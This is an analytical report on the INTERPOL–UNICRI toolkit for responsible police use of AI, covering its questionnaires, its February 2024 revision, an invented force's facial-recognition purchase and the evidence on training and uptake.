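# The INTERPOL–UNICRI Responsible AI Toolkit after its launch: revision, training and use by police forces

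## What the toolkit is and what was promised after its launch

The Toolkit for Responsible AI Innovation in Law Enforcement, or AI Toolkit, is a set of guidance documents and questionnaires for police forces that develop, buy or use artificial intelligence. INTERPOL and the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI) wrote it together. INTERPOL, the International Criminal Police Organization, links the police forces of its member countries but has no command over them. The two organizations released the toolkit at a police science congress in Singapore on 8 June 2023, with funding from the European Union (INTERPOL, 2023). The current text is a revised edition dated February 2024.

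INTERPOL worked on the toolkit through the INTERPOL Responsible AI Lab (I-RAIL), a unit of its Innovation Centre in Singapore, and UNICRI worked through its Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics. In a leaflet about I-RAIL, INTERPOL said it wanted the lab to become, in time, the focal point on responsible police use of AI for its member countries, which then numbered 195. It also used the leaflet to invite police agencies to second staff to the lab.

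Police forces can use all, part or none of the toolkit, which has no inspectorate or penalties. According to the launch statement, national authorities "retain full autonomy over their AI journey". Each document opens with a disclaimer that its contents are for information only. Agencies still have to obey their own national law on data protection, evidence and human rights.

### The documents and the five principles

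The toolkit consists of a user guide and seven resources, which UNICRI (2023) listed at the launch:

- README file: the user guide, which explains how to find one's way through the rest.
- Introduction to Responsible AI Innovation: basic terms, common police uses of AI, and the human rights and ethical ideas behind the principles.
- Principles for Responsible AI Innovation: the five core principles, with worked examples.
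- Organizational Roadmap: advice to police chiefs on the culture, staff and procedures a force needs.
- Organizational Readiness Assessment Questionnaire: a form on which a force rates its own preparedness.
- Risk Assessment Questionnaire: a form for rating the harms that one particular AI system could cause.
- Responsible AI Innovation in Action Workbook: exercises for the team in charge of an AI project, from planning to use.
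- Technical Reference Book: a fuller account of data, algorithms and the main police applications.

Vincent Danjean, who heads the Innovation Centre's laboratory, still listed the same seven resources in slides two years later (Danjean (2025), in *In-house AI use cases*).

The toolkit is based on five core principles. INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Principles for Responsible AI Innovation* (2024) sets them out, along with narrower "instrumental" principles that help to achieve them. Lawfulness means following the applicable law, including human rights law. If an AI system interferes with someone's rights, the police force needs a legal basis and a legitimate goal, and the interference must be necessary for that goal and the least intrusive way of reaching it. Minimization of harm covers damage to people, society and the environment, even where nobody's rights are at stake. Accuracy, safety and efficiency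 fall under this principle. INTERPOL and UNICRI chose "minimization" over "do no harm" because they accept that some harm can be justified.

Human autonomy means protecting people's capacity and right to govern themselves, whether they are officers, suspects, victims or bystanders. In practice, this requires human control over the system, privacy, and enough openness for people to understand what the system does. Fairness means treating people justly and without discrimination, and giving them a way to challenge a result and obtain redress. Good governance means being able to trace, audit and answer for decisions. Lawfulness underpins the other four principles.

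### How a force would use it to buy facial recognition

Suppose that Northport, an invented police force, wants to buy software that compares stills from shop cameras with its database of custody photographs.

Northport's leadership starts with INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Organizational Readiness Assessment Questionnaire* (2024). It contains 57 statements in three parts, such as "We invest in providing training for the end-users of our AI systems." The respondent scores each statement from 0 (untrue, or don't know) to 4 (very true) and adds up the scores for each part. At least two people should do this separately, and the more conservative result counts. Northport's head of technology scores 41, 38 and 27. The deputy chief, who is less familiar with the plans but knows the paperwork better, scores 34, 33 and 14, so Northport uses her result.

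| Part | Statements | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Northport |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Culture | 18 | 0–14 | 15–29 | 30–43 | 44–58 | 59–72 | 34 (Level 3) |
| People and expertise | 21 | 0–17 | 18–34 | 35–51 | 52–68 | 69–84 | 33 (Level 2) |
| Processes | 18 | 0–14 | 15–29 | 30–43 | 44–58 | 59–72 | 14 (Level 1) |

The scorecard has a line for the total but no ranges for converting it to a level, so Northport receives three different levels with no rule for combining them.

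At Level 1, a force has little or no experience of AI. At Level 2, it explores AI and its responsible use in a controlled setting, and at Level 3 it rolls systems out after a successful pilot, under more formal procedures. At Level 4, it moves from simple tasks to complex ones, and INTERPOL and UNICRI give surveillance and facial recognition as examples. At Level 5, it uses AI in many core functions, with robust safeguards. The level descriptions largely track how much AI a force uses, but most of the statements concern how well it has prepared, so a force can score at Level 1 while already running facial recognition. The recommendations for Levels 1 to 3 include strategies, training and oversight, but none of them is to delay buying a high-risk system until the score improves.

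For its weak score on processes Northport turns to INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Organizational Roadmap* (2024). The chief should appoint someone to assess whether the force needs AI at all, have the public relations office survey and consult the public, adopt a responsible AI strategy and a risk management policy, and set up an independent oversight committee with expertise in fields such as law and ethics. A small force may give the committee's job to one or more individuals, though INTERPOL and UNICRI warn that this can create a bottleneck and that no single person has all the expertise. Northport should also keep some technical staff of its own even if it buys a finished product. (The sentence on this point in the revised text has evidently lost a "not": as printed, it advises agencies to "rely exclusively on an external provider".)

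One recommendation that applies directly to Northport's plan is that the people who use facial recognition should be trained forensic facial examiners, able to compare two faces feature by feature. INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Introduction to Responsible AI Innovation* (2024) explains that this is because officers may trust an automated result blindly. It cites a 2018 case in which police arrested and held an innocent person from an ethnic minority after a false identification in a theft investigation that used facial recognition.

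The project team then uses INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Responsible AI Innovation in Action Workbook* (2024). In the planning exercises, the team answers questions on each of the five principles, lists everyone the system would affect, compares the force's present performance with the performance it wants, and asks whether it could solve the problem without AI. It also chooses whether to build the system, outsource it, develop it jointly or buy it off the shelf, and considers how it could be misused. The last planning exercise is the response to risk, which the team can do only after completing the separate risk assessment.

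INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2024) consists of 24 pairs of questions: one pair on lawfulness, six on minimization of harm, eight on human autonomy and nine on fairness. Good governance has no pair of its own, because INTERPOL and UNICRI treat it as something that raises or lowers the other risks. In each pair the team rates how likely a harm is, from 1 to 5, and how serious it would be, from 1 (insignificant) to 5 (catastrophic). The risk score is the product:

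risk = likelihood × impact

A score of 1 to 3 is low, 4 to 6 medium, 8 to 12 high and 15 to 25 extreme. Risks are scored separately, with no overall total. The team passes the results to a "risk owner", someone with the authority to act on them. That person can reduce the risk, monitor it, commission an outside audit or drop the system, among other responses. Only low risks are acceptable, and any higher risk calls for measures to reduce it to low.

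On the question about harm from inaccurate results, Northport's team rates a wrongful arrest as possible (3) and severe (4), which gives a score of 12, a high risk. The team then requires two facial examiners to confirm every match and lowers the likelihood to unlikely (2), but the score is 8, which is still high. Even at "very unlikely" (1) it would be 4, a medium risk. A harm rated severe or catastrophic can therefore never become a low risk through lower likelihood alone, a consequence not stated in the questionnaire. Read strictly, the toolkit's rule would oblige Northport either to make a wrongful match less damaging, for instance by forbidding arrests based on a match, or to give up the purchase. Northport could also simply rate the impact as moderate, since nobody outside the force checks the ratings.

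Procurement comes next, and the workbook has separate exercises for it. Northport should ask vendors whether independent testers have measured the software's accuracy, whether accuracy holds across demographic groups, whether the training data represents the local population, and whether trade secrets in the contract would block an audit. Facial recognition software estimates the probability that two images show the same person and reports a match above a set threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones. INTERPOL and UNICRI note that some systems exceed 99% accuracy in ideal conditions but fall below 80% with side views or poor cameras, so a vendor's figure from well-lit portraits would be weak evidence of accuracy on stills from a shop's camera.

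At the end of the principles exercise, the team writes down whether the project "sufficiently" fulfils each of the five principles, and why. If possible, people who did not answer the earlier questions should do this. A manager then ticks one of three boxes (proceed, do not proceed, or take steps to improve named principles) and signs and dates the page. The workbook sets no pass mark. If Northport buys the system, the team repeats the risk assessment during use and has a plan ready for switching the system off.

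### The promises of 2023

The organisers made their most demanding promises before the launch, in a factsheet of February 2023 (INTERPOL and UNICRI, 2023). They said that INTERPOL and police agencies from different countries would each test the toolkit in an operational setting, and that particular countries or regions would receive pilot training. A version 2.0, "tested by national law enforcement agencies", was to follow, on a timeline whose last date is November 2023. They also promised training and certification for agencies, and tailored help for countries drafting national guidelines or strategies on police AI.

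INTERPOL used looser wording in its June launch statement. It mentioned regular updates, capacity building and support for national guidelines, but not operational testing or certification. On its page about the toolkit, UNICRI added a web-based interactive version, training for agencies, mentoring of senior police executives, and work on what shapes public opinion of police AI. On its page, INTERPOL planned awareness raising, training and selected joint projects with member countries.

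None of these texts gives a number of agencies or names a pilot country, so some of the promises are hard to hold anyone to. It is easy to check whether a web version, a certificate or a tested second edition exists, but a single workshop would count as "capacity building". Operational testing was probably the most valuable promise, because it would have shown whether busy officers can complete the forms and whether two teams assessing the same system reach similar scores.

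### Four degrees of uptake

Even if INTERPOL and UNICRI kept every promise, that would be evidence of their own work, not of police forces using the toolkit. Police use has four levels, each with its own kind of record.

Reach means that officers have heard of the toolkit or attended a session on it. Attendance lists, event reports and download counts would be evidence of it. It would count as reach if Northport's deputy chief spent a day at an INTERPOL workshop and practised the risk questionnaire on a made-up case.

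"Trial" means that an agency has completed one of the toolkit's questionnaires or exercises on its own organisation or systems. The evidence would be a completed scorecard, a table of risk scores for a named system or a signed workbook page. If none of these were available, the evidence would be a statement by the agency that it did the exercise.

Adoption means that an agency has written the toolkit into its policy, procurement or approval procedure. Evidence of this would be a police AI policy, standing order or tender document that names the toolkit. The name is needed because many sets of AI principles include lawfulness, fairness and accountability, so a policy that uses these words may not be based on INTERPOL's work.

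Effect means that an agency made a different decision about an AI system because it used the toolkit. This is the hardest to establish because it requires a record of what the agency intended beforehand as well as what it did afterwards. Northport's file would be such a record if it contained a plan to buy the software, a risk score of 12 for wrongful arrest, and a manager's signed decision to stop or change the purchase because of that score.

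An agency need not pass through these degrees in order. An interior ministry could put the toolkit into its procurement rules before any force had completed a questionnaire. The records differ in how likely they are to become public. Policies and tenders are often published, while completed questionnaires usually stay in police files. The instructions for the two questionnaires include no step for returning results to INTERPOL or UNICRI, although, according to the disclaimer, both would like a copy of any document that uses or quotes the toolkit. A lack of published records is therefore stronger evidence that agencies have not adopted the toolkit than that they have not tried it.

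## What the revised edition of February 2024 changed

INTERPOL and UNICRI revised the toolkit eight months after its launch. They presented the new text in Singapore on 20–22 February 2024, at their fourth Global Meeting on Responsible AI for Law Enforcement, and INTERPOL announced it publicly on 6 March. The toolkit still consists of a user guide and seven resources, now marked "Revised February 2024".

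INTERPOL's announcement, *Revised toolkit empowers law enforcement with responsible AI practices* (2024), lists four main changes: more recommendations on AI governance and ethics, fuller guidance on writing an AI strategy, examples and case studies that show "the meaning and severity of each question", and alignment with new law and technology. INTERPOL did not indicate where these changes appear in the documents. Passages in the revised risk questionnaire and the Organizational Roadmap probably correspond to the first three, but the evidence that these passages are new comes from INTERPOL's summary, not from a comparison with the 2023 text. Part of the Principles can be compared directly with the earlier text, and that part changed very little.

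### Examples of harm in the risk questionnaire

The most useful change for an officer is probably the set of examples in the Risk Assessment Questionnaire. Above each of the 24 pairs of questions, INTERPOL and UNICRI list three to five harms for the team to consider. For the question about inaccurate results, these are wrongful arrests, discrimination against people whom the training data misrepresents, time wasted on tracking the wrong people, and a loss of trust if the public learns that the system is inaccurate. With this list, the project team at Northport, the invented force that wants to buy facial recognition, would have to consider what happens to a person the software wrongly identifies, whereas the question alone might lead them to think only about the software's error rate.

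The examples explain what the questions mean more than they show how severe each harm is. They have no scores, and a wrongful arrest is in the same list as a waste of police time. To rate severity, the team has to use a glossary at the back, which defines a "moderate" impact as a significant disruption from which recovery is relatively straightforward. A "severe" impact means serious harm, such as significant harm to individuals or considerable legal implications, and recovery could be difficult or costly.

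Suppose Northport arrests a man on a false match and releases him the next morning. One team could rate that moderate (3) because he is home within a day, and another could rate it severe (4) because he has lost his liberty and may sue. If both teams think such an arrest very unlikely (1), the first team gets a score of 3, a low risk that the force may accept, and the second gets 4, a medium risk that it should reduce. One worked example with a score would have helped here.

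Some of the examples also fit their questions badly. INTERPOL and UNICRI limit the questionnaire to harm to individuals and communities and leave financial risk to other assessments. Yet the examples for the question on excessive costs include a negative return on investment and extra costs for the police agency itself.

The revision may also have added a step to the risk assessment. Emerj's *UNICRI-Approved Responsible AI Toolkits for Law Enforcement*, an undated summary for business readers, describes five steps: preparation, assessment, interpretation, communication and maintenance. The revised questionnaire has six steps, and the additional one, responding to the risk, includes the rule that a force should accept only low risks. If Emerj was summarising the 2023 edition, the revision added a rule for acting on the scores, which the questionnaire had lacked. This evidence is weak, because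 Emerj did not name the edition and may have left a step out.

### Governance measures and the strategy guide

The additional recommendations on governance and ethics are harder to locate. The closest match seems to be an annex to the risk questionnaire, which lists 33 measures for reducing risk, grouped under four of the five principles. The measures include a public register of the AI systems a force uses, a log of who authorised each decision, regular external audits, and a complaints procedure for people harmed by a system.

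Northport's team could consult this annex as soon as it had scored wrongful arrest as a high risk. The team would find ideas there but no guidance on choosing between them, because INTERPOL and UNICRI do not link the measures to particular questions or estimate how far each would lower a score. Most of the measures make a harm less likely or easier to detect, which is not enough to turn a severe harm into a low risk. The complaints procedure is one of the few that might reduce the impact, by making mistakes easier to correct.

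The guidance on strategy is easier to find. In an annex to the roadmap, INTERPOL and UNICRI explain what a responsible AI strategy is and what it normally contains, including a vision, possible uses of AI, a timeline, a budget and measures of success. They also describe twelve steps for writing one. A force first completes the readiness assessment, sets its goals, looks for places where AI could help, and writes a vision. It then adopts principles, plans its projects, hires and trains people, and finds partners. The remaining steps cover monitoring, legal and ethical considerations, communication and regular review.

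A police chief with no strategy could use the annex to write a first draft, which is an improvement if the 2023 edition had nothing similar. But the annex reads like an adapted guide for companies. It refers to "business goals" and to getting the most from AI investments, and one aim of the vision is to inspire staff "to embrace AI adoption". None of the twelve steps is to ask whether the force needs AI, although the main text makes that the starting point.

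The risk questionnaire first appears in the ninth step, as a way to monitor projects and gather feedback from stakeholders. That is late, since INTERPOL and UNICRI recommend in the questionnaire itself that it be used early in design and development. The form is also written for the project team and has no part for outsiders to fill in. INTERPOL and UNICRI call the steps indicative, so a force may reorder them, but inexperienced forces are the most likely to follow them as printed.

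The roadmap includes a case study on body-worn cameras and officers' resistance to them. The case study is probably not new to the revised edition, because one of its endnotes cites a newspaper article accessed in September 2022, nine months before the first edition came out.

### The Principles in both editions

The Principles for Responsible AI Innovation is the foundation for the other documents. From its opening pages to the passage on robustness and safety, the 2023 and 2024 editions have the same structure, the same definitions and the same five-step example about scanning seized devices for evidence of child abuse. INTERPOL and UNICRI added an endnote and made small changes of wording, of which these are typical:

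| Subject | June 2023 | February 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability and security | Agencies "should certify" that their systems have both | Agencies "should confirm" that their systems have both |
| What responsible innovation covers | "developing, procuring, and using" AI systems | "developing, procuring, and deploying" AI systems |
| After an investigation closes | Officers stop scanning "the confiscated devices" | Officers stop scanning "the apprehended devices" |

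Only the first of these could affect what an officer does. In the 2023 edition, INTERPOL and UNICRI asked a force to "certify" its systems, which suggests a formal guarantee. A force like Northport has no laboratory and could not honestly give one. The revised edition uses "confirm", and a force can confirm that software is reliable and secure by reading independent test results and questioning the vendor. The new wording is more realistic but also less demanding, because a careless force could treat the vendor's brochure as confirmation. Neither edition specifies in this passage what evidence is enough, but the revised text soon afterwards, under accuracy, calls for "rigorous and scientific testing" before a system goes into mainstream use.

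The third change made the text worse, since police apprehend people and confiscate devices.

### Whose feedback prompted the changes

INTERPOL based the revision on "extensive consultation with stakeholders", according to its announcement, but it did not name the stakeholders or report what they said.

The consultation behind the original toolkit is better documented. UNICRI dates the expert group that commented on the drafts to November 2020 and says that it also consulted police, industry, academics, judges and prosecutors, human rights experts and the general public. INTERPOL (2022) recorded three online meetings of the expert group in 2021, the first on examples of police AI and the second on the principles. All of this took place before any police force could use the finished toolkit.

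Results from pilot users would be more informative, but neither INTERPOL's announcement nor the revised Introduction, roadmap or risk questionnaire mentions a test by a police force.

The text also has flaws that a serious trial would probably have exposed. For example, the scoring rule never rates a severe harm as low risk, however unlikely the harm is, and the roadmap's advice on outside providers is missing a "not".

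Without published pilot results, the revision is evidence only that INTERPOL and UNICRI kept working on the toolkit, not that anyone uses it. Pilot results would have counted as evidence of trial, the second of the four degrees of uptake.

### How the text has aged

The fourth announced change, alignment with new law and technology, is the least convincing. In the Introduction, INTERPOL and UNICRI mention the EU's AI Act only in an endnote, as a proposal of April 2021. The Act was still formally a proposal in February 2024, but EU negotiators had agreed on its substance two months earlier. The roadmap's examples of important regional laws omit the Act but include a 2016 directive on network security that the EU had decided in 2022 to replace.

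The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its first bans have applied since February 2025. One forbids using profiling alone to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime. In the Introduction, INTERPOL and UNICRI discuss the dangers of predictive policing at length, but say of its legality only that it "might be subject to legal restrictions in some jurisdictions". They also state that no international or regional convention on AI and human rights exists yet, but the Council of Europe adopted one in May 2024. INTERPOL and UNICRI repeatedly tell agencies to check the law that applies to them, but a European force cannot rely on these documents to learn what that law is.

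The Introduction has about a page on generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, images or sound. INTERPOL and UNICRI explain deepfakes and warn that criminals could use a chatbot to help them write malware. Their only example of police use is an undercover officer infiltrating a criminal network with an artificial profile picture and machine-written posts. They do not discuss the legal or ethical limits of such deception, whereas their example on predictive policing consists mostly of warnings. These passages may predate the revision, since they cite a Europol report on ChatGPT published in March 2023, before the toolkit's launch.

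The Introduction does not deal with more ordinary uses, such as an officer asking a chatbot to summarise a case file or draft a report, or with the risk that the chatbot will make up a detail. The risk questionnaire cites the UN human rights office's 2023 list of harms from generative AI as a source, but none of its questions is specifically about generated content. Northport could assess a report-writing tool with the general question on inaccuracy, but the examples given for that question would not alert it to the possibility of an invented sentence in a witness statement. The Introduction refers readers to INTERPOL and UNICRI's *Technical Reference Book* for fuller explanations of the technology.

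Some general statements are also out of date. INTERPOL and UNICRI wrote in the Introduction that AI systems "cannot come up with completely new, creative solutions" and gave this as one reason for keeping humans in charge. In 2026 this is no longer a safe argument. Their other reasons, such as the need to correct biased results and to make moral judgements, do not depend on how capable the systems are.

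### Later editions and the two planned guides

The February 2024 edition appears to be the latest. In May 2026, INTERPOL's web page *Artificial Intelligence Toolkit* still described the toolkit as published in June 2023 and mentioned no later edition. In August 2026, UNICRI's main page on the toolkit mentioned none either and still listed the interactive web version among the next steps. The risk questionnaire has had at least one small correction since the revision. Its last page records a "2025 Update" that fixed minor errors but doesn't list them, and its cover still has the 2024 date. Two forces using the "February 2024" questionnaire could therefore have slightly different texts.

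In their factsheet, INTERPOL and UNICRI (2023) promised additional resources to reflect changes in technology and regulation. The revised toolkit still has seven resources, but INTERPOL and UNICRI now plan to add to it through AI-POL, their EU-funded follow-up project with police agencies in five countries. As of May 2026, according to UNICRI's project page *AI-POL*, the project is to produce two guidance documents, one on generative AI in law enforcement and one on AI in counter-terrorism. Both are meant to cover specific uses and help agencies "move from principles to implementation". UNICRI gave no titles or publication dates, and it is unclear whether either has appeared.

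The guide on generative AI would fill the larger gap. A useful version would tell officers whether they may put case material into a commercial chatbot, who must check a machine-written report against the evidence, and whether the defence should be told that a machine drafted it. The counter-terrorism guide would have to deal with secrecy. In the roadmap, INTERPOL and UNICRI advise forces to publish what an AI system is for, how they use it and how it performed in audits, as far as this does not compromise investigations. In counter-terrorism, that exception could cover nearly everything, and the existing text gives forces little help in deciding how much they can still disclose.

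## Training and country pilots as the organisers report them

Since the launch, INTERPOL and UNICRI have presented the toolkit to police officers at webinars, conferences and workshops. Almost all the public information about these sessions comes from the organisers, their hosts and people who worked on the toolkit, and most of it is brief.

| Date | Session | Audience | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
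| Before 13 November 2023 | First two sessions of UNICRI's pilot training series | Unknown | Unknown |
| 13 November 2023 | Third pilot session, a webinar hosted by the EU's police training agency (CEPOL) | 250 from across Europe | Unknown, one day at most |
| 20–22 February 2024 | Toolkit session and workshops at the 4th Global Meeting, Singapore | Some of the 120 or more at the meeting | Part of a three-day meeting |
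| 7 March 2024 | Workshop at the World Police Summit, Dubai | Unknown | Part of one day |
| By 23 July 2024 | Talk and roundtable for Australian and New Zealand police | Unknown | Unknown |
| By June 2025 | INTERPOL's online course T.R.A.I.L. | Unknown | One week |
| August 2025 | First AI-POL leadership workshop, Curitiba, Brazil | Unknown | Unknown |
| Undated, probably 2025 | Session for US police chiefs | 60 | Unknown |

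### The pilot series and the Singapore workshops

The best documented session is the CEPOL webinar. According to UNICRI's *Successful conclusion of the webinar on responsible AI innovation in law enforcement* (2023), the 250 participants included police officers, border guards and customs officers. Staff of UNICRI and INTERPOL introduced the toolkit and explained how an agency can prepare for AI and develop, buy and deploy systems responsibly. That is nearly the toolkit's whole subject, so the participants can't have studied any one document in depth. UNICRI mentions no exercise, and with 250 people online it would have been hard to help anyone fill in a questionnaire.

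UNICRI called this webinar the third session of a "global pilot training series". Its list of news about the toolkit includes the webinar but neither of the earlier sessions, and the item before the webinar dates from December 2022, six months before the launch. The word "global" may mean that the first two sessions were for other regions. The gap matters because those sessions may have been the first time police officers worked with the finished toolkit. A pilot should also produce lessons for later courses, but UNICRI's account of the third session contains none.

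UNICRI (2024) counted more than 120 participants at the Singapore meeting in February 2024, but this figure included AI experts from universities and industry as well as police officers. Security on Screen's *Revised INTERPOL toolkit empowers law enforcement with responsible AI practices*, a repost of INTERPOL's press release, adds that the meeting included a session on the toolkit and workshops designed for the event. It is unclear how many people attended these, since the programme also covered counter-terrorism, smart cities and other subjects. INTERPOL and UNICRI released the revised edition at the same meeting, so nothing officers said in the workshops could have influenced it.

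UNICRI also reported that the organisers "unveiled a web-based version" of the toolkit in Singapore. Participants may have seen a prototype, since in 2026 UNICRI still listed the web version as a future step.

### What participants do in a scenario exercise

The fullest description of a training exercise is in *Responsible AI Innovation in Law Enforcement* (2024), the World Police Summit's programme entry for a workshop that UNICRI and INTERPOL planned for 7 March 2024 in Dubai. Instructors were to first explain responsible AI innovation, its principles, and what an agency needs to apply them. Participants would then receive a hypothetical scenario, look for its legal, ethical and organizational problems, and use the toolkit together to find responsible ways of handling them.

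The programme does not include the scenario, so the following one is invented. It follows the same steps and uses questions from the toolkit.

In a training scenario, a company offers a city police force a free six-month trial of software that forecasts where burglaries will happen. The company would train the software on ten years of the force's crime reports, and the chief wants an answer by Friday. Six officers from different countries discuss the offer. One asks whether the law allows the force to give a company so much data about victims and suspects. Another points out that many of the reports come from districts that the police already patrol heavily, so the software may keep sending patrols to the same streets. A third asks who in the force has the authority to accept the offer, and none of the officers can find such a person in the scenario.

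The group then opens the toolkit's workbook, which includes the question of whether the force could solve the problem without AI. Someone suggests visiting recent victims, whose homes burglars may target again. Using the risk questionnaire, the group rates unfair treatment of people in the heavily patrolled districts as likely (4) and moderate (3), for a high-risk score of 12. The roadmap's advice on the missing decision-maker is to adopt a risk management policy and set up an oversight committee. The group tells the rest of the room that it would turn down the offer until the force has a legal basis, an approval procedure and a way of checking its crime data for bias.

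Officers probably learn more from this exercise than from a lecture, because they have to find the right document for each problem. But it is much easier than the real task, because the instructors have put the problems in the scenario for participants to find, and no participant has already lobbied for the software. Because the case is made up, the exercise counts towards the toolkit's reach but not as a trial of it.

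Workshops like this could also test the toolkit with little extra effort if every table scored the same scenario and the organisers compared the results. INTERPOL and UNICRI have not reported any such comparison from Singapore or Dubai.

### The police forum and the online course

The next session on record was for police in Australia and New Zealand. The two countries' policing advisory agency, ANZPAA (2024), reports that Christian Bratz, INTERPOL's assistant director for strategic innovation, gave a talk based on the toolkit. A roundtable followed with Janis Dalins of the AiLECS Lab, which researches AI for law enforcement, and Sam Bremner, a detective and senior policy officer from Victoria Police and ANZPAA. They discussed ethics, how to implement responsible AI, and future developments.

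ANZPAA published the session on 23 July 2024, which may not be the day it took place. Any police employee in the two countries can get access with an official email address, but ANZPAA does not say how many people took part or watched. Bremner's presence may matter more than the size of the audience, because a policy officer is better placed than most to bring the toolkit into a force's rules.

INTERPOL also has an online course, Training on Responsible AI Innovation in Law Enforcement, or T.R.A.I.L. INTERPOL's *I-Learn Catalogue* (2025) listed it by June 2025, and the *I-Learn Catalogue* (2026) still listed it a year later. The one-week course is in English and is a "small private online course", in which a limited group works through the material and completes assignments, with some contact with instructors. Officers apply through their country's National Central Bureau, which connects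 its police with INTERPOL.

T.R.A.I.L. lasts a week, which is longer than a webinar but shorter than any other course of this kind for which INTERPOL gives a length. The others last from two to eight weeks. The assignments in T.R.A.I.L. might show whether officers had understood the material. Seven of the eleven courses are available in at least one language besides English. INTERPOL's specialised units start these courses on their own initiative, so a course's listing in the catalogue doesn't prove that it has run. There are no enrolment or completion figures.

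Responsible use is a small part of what INTERPOL offers on AI. The 2026 catalogue lists 18 recorded webinars by INTERPOL's Innovation Centre from 2024 onwards. Four have AI in the title, including one on monitoring prisons, but none of the 18 titles mentions the toolkit or responsible AI.

A draft online lesson from February 2026, *Module 3*, suggests how self-study on the toolkit might look. It has five recordings, one on each core principle, which together last just under five minutes. It also has short texts explaining the 17 narrower principles and study tips such as taking breaks and not multitasking. By the end, learners should be able to describe the principles and follow the process for applying them, but there are no test questions. The instruction that agencies "confirm" that a system is reliable and secure matches the wording of the revised edition. The text doesn't include a publisher's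 name, so it is unclear whether the lesson belongs to T.R.A.I.L.

### Thousands of officers and 60 police chiefs

The largest claim about training comes from *Law enforcement is learning how to use AI more ethically*, an undated article on Northeastern University's news site. It reports that thousands of officers have had training with the toolkit and that Cansu Canca led a session for 60 US police chiefs "this year". Canca helped design the toolkit and directs responsible AI practice at the university's Institute for Experiential AI. The article also describes executive training as starting soon in five countries on three continents, which matches AI-POL and suggests that the article dates from 2025.

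The public attendance figures add up to hundreds of people, not thousands. The CEPOL webinar, the Singapore meeting and the session for US chiefs come to about 430, even if everyone at the Singapore meeting is counted as a trained officer. The 2025 Global Meeting, which was not a course on the toolkit, would add 200 or more, for a total of about 630. To reach even 2,000, about 1,400 more people would have to have attended sessions for which INTERPOL and UNICRI have published no numbers.

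The claim may well be true if "training" includes an introductory webinar. Six more webinars the size of CEPOL's would be enough, and the first two pilot sessions, the online course and conference talks must have reached some people. It is much less likely that thousands of officers have practised with the questionnaires. Northeastern University gives no breakdown by country or type of session, and it calls the toolkit itself a training programme, which blurs the difference between teaching people about the toolkit and having them use it.

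The figure of 60 chiefs is more credible because it is specific and Canca led the session herself. Sixty is a small number in a country with roughly 18,000 police agencies, but chiefs can decide whether their forces buy a system, which most webinar participants cannot. The content also sounds useful. Canca says that she starts by asking whether an agency needs AI at all, and that a force that cannot protect its data or check for bias should not be too ambitious yet. This warning is clearer than what a force gets from the readiness assessment. There is no public information on how long the session lasted, who hosted it, or whether any of the chiefs later completed an assessment.

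The same is true of the other sessions. The organisers' reports contain no tests of what participants learned, no follow-up some months later and no count of completed questionnaires. The attendance figures are decent evidence that several hundred people have heard of the toolkit, but UNICRI would have learned more about uptake by sending even a short email to the 250 people from the CEPOL webinar, asking whether they had used any of the forms and on what system.

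### The 15 testing countries

According to DataEthics.eu's *New Toolkit for Responsible AI Innovation*, 15 countries were "already testing the toolkit". The post is undated, but it mentions an online version planned for early 2024, so it was probably written in the second half of 2023. According to a note at the end, the post's author had been a consultant on the toolkit.

There is some reason to believe the claim, because a consultant could have known about tests that were not public, and the timing fits the operational tests that INTERPOL and UNICRI had promised for 2023. But it is unclear what the claim means. One agency in each of the 15 countries might have assessed its own system, which would be a trial, or officers from those countries might have joined the pilot training, which would show only how many countries the training reached.

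DataEthics.eu does not name the countries or agencies, explain how they tested the toolkit or report any results. UNICRI's accounts of the November webinar and the Singapore meeting don't mention the tests, although a test in 15 countries would have been its best news. This omission makes it somewhat more likely that the claim refers only to officers in training sessions. Even if there were real tests, outsiders can't learn anything from them without the results.

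### AI-POL and the meeting in Curitiba

The organisers are more specific about AI-POL, the EU-funded follow-up project, and name the countries: Brazil, India, Kazakhstan, Nigeria and Oman. The first AI-POL workshop took place in August 2025, alongside the 5th Global Meeting on AI for Law Enforcement. UNICRI's *5th Global Meeting on Artificial Intelligence for Law Enforcement* (2025) announced the meeting for 26–28 August 2025 in Curitiba, and INTERPOL's *Innovation Snapshots* (2025), a newsletter from that October, confirms that it took place on those days. The EU Global Threats programme's *Opening Ceremony at the 5th Global Meeting on AI for Law Enforcement* (2026) is dated 15 June 2026 because that is when the web page was published.

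INTERPOL counted more than 200 experts from 42 countries and 48 speakers in Curitiba. These figures are higher than for Singapore, but they are weaker evidence about the toolkit. The 2024 meeting was on "Responsible AI for Law Enforcement". The 2025 meeting's name omitted the word "responsible", and its theme was "Advancing Public Safety with AI". It covered AI readiness and new police applications, criminals' use of AI, and preparing for future developments. Neither UNICRI's announcement nor INTERPOL's summary mentions the toolkit. INTERPOL's secretary general, Valdecy Urquiza, asked each participant to make one concrete commitment, such as a joint pilot project or a new training course, but the newsletter does not record what anyone promised.

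The project has three workstreams. The first, on leadership, consists of discussions with senior officers in their own countries and executive training on AI and digital transformation. The second is about public trust, and the third is to produce the two guidance documents on generative AI and counter-terrorism. In a project description on an EU website, dated 19 June 2025, UNICRI and INTERPOL listed further activities:

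- help for agencies in carrying out readiness assessments and writing a strategy for responsible AI
- national workshops and a global session on AI in counter-terrorism
- a focus group and two pilots on public trust and transparency
- a worldwide public campaign about responsible AI in policing

The first leadership workshop is the only project activity that the EU Global Threats programme reported as completed by June 2026. The programme did not report how many people took part or what they did. In the earlier project description, written two months before the workshop, UNICRI and INTERPOL worded expected results as if they had already been achieved. Under "Results", they wrote that the leadership of five agencies "has developed the required capacity" to make informed decisions about AI.

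The readiness assessments are the part of AI-POL most worth watching, because each one would be a trial of the toolkit by a named country's police. They could also be better than the usual self-assessment, because a visitor from UNICRI could ask for evidence, such as the course records if Northport's head of technology gave the force a 4 for training its staff. An agency might still mark itself down in the hope of more support, or up to impress INTERPOL, but five assessments would be more useful with someone asking questions than without.

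It is uncertain whether the readiness assessments are still going ahead. UNICRI's description of the three workstreams doesn't mention them, nor does the EU's page of June 2026, and neither page reports a completed assessment. They may have become part of the leadership discussions, or the organisers may have left them out of a short summary.

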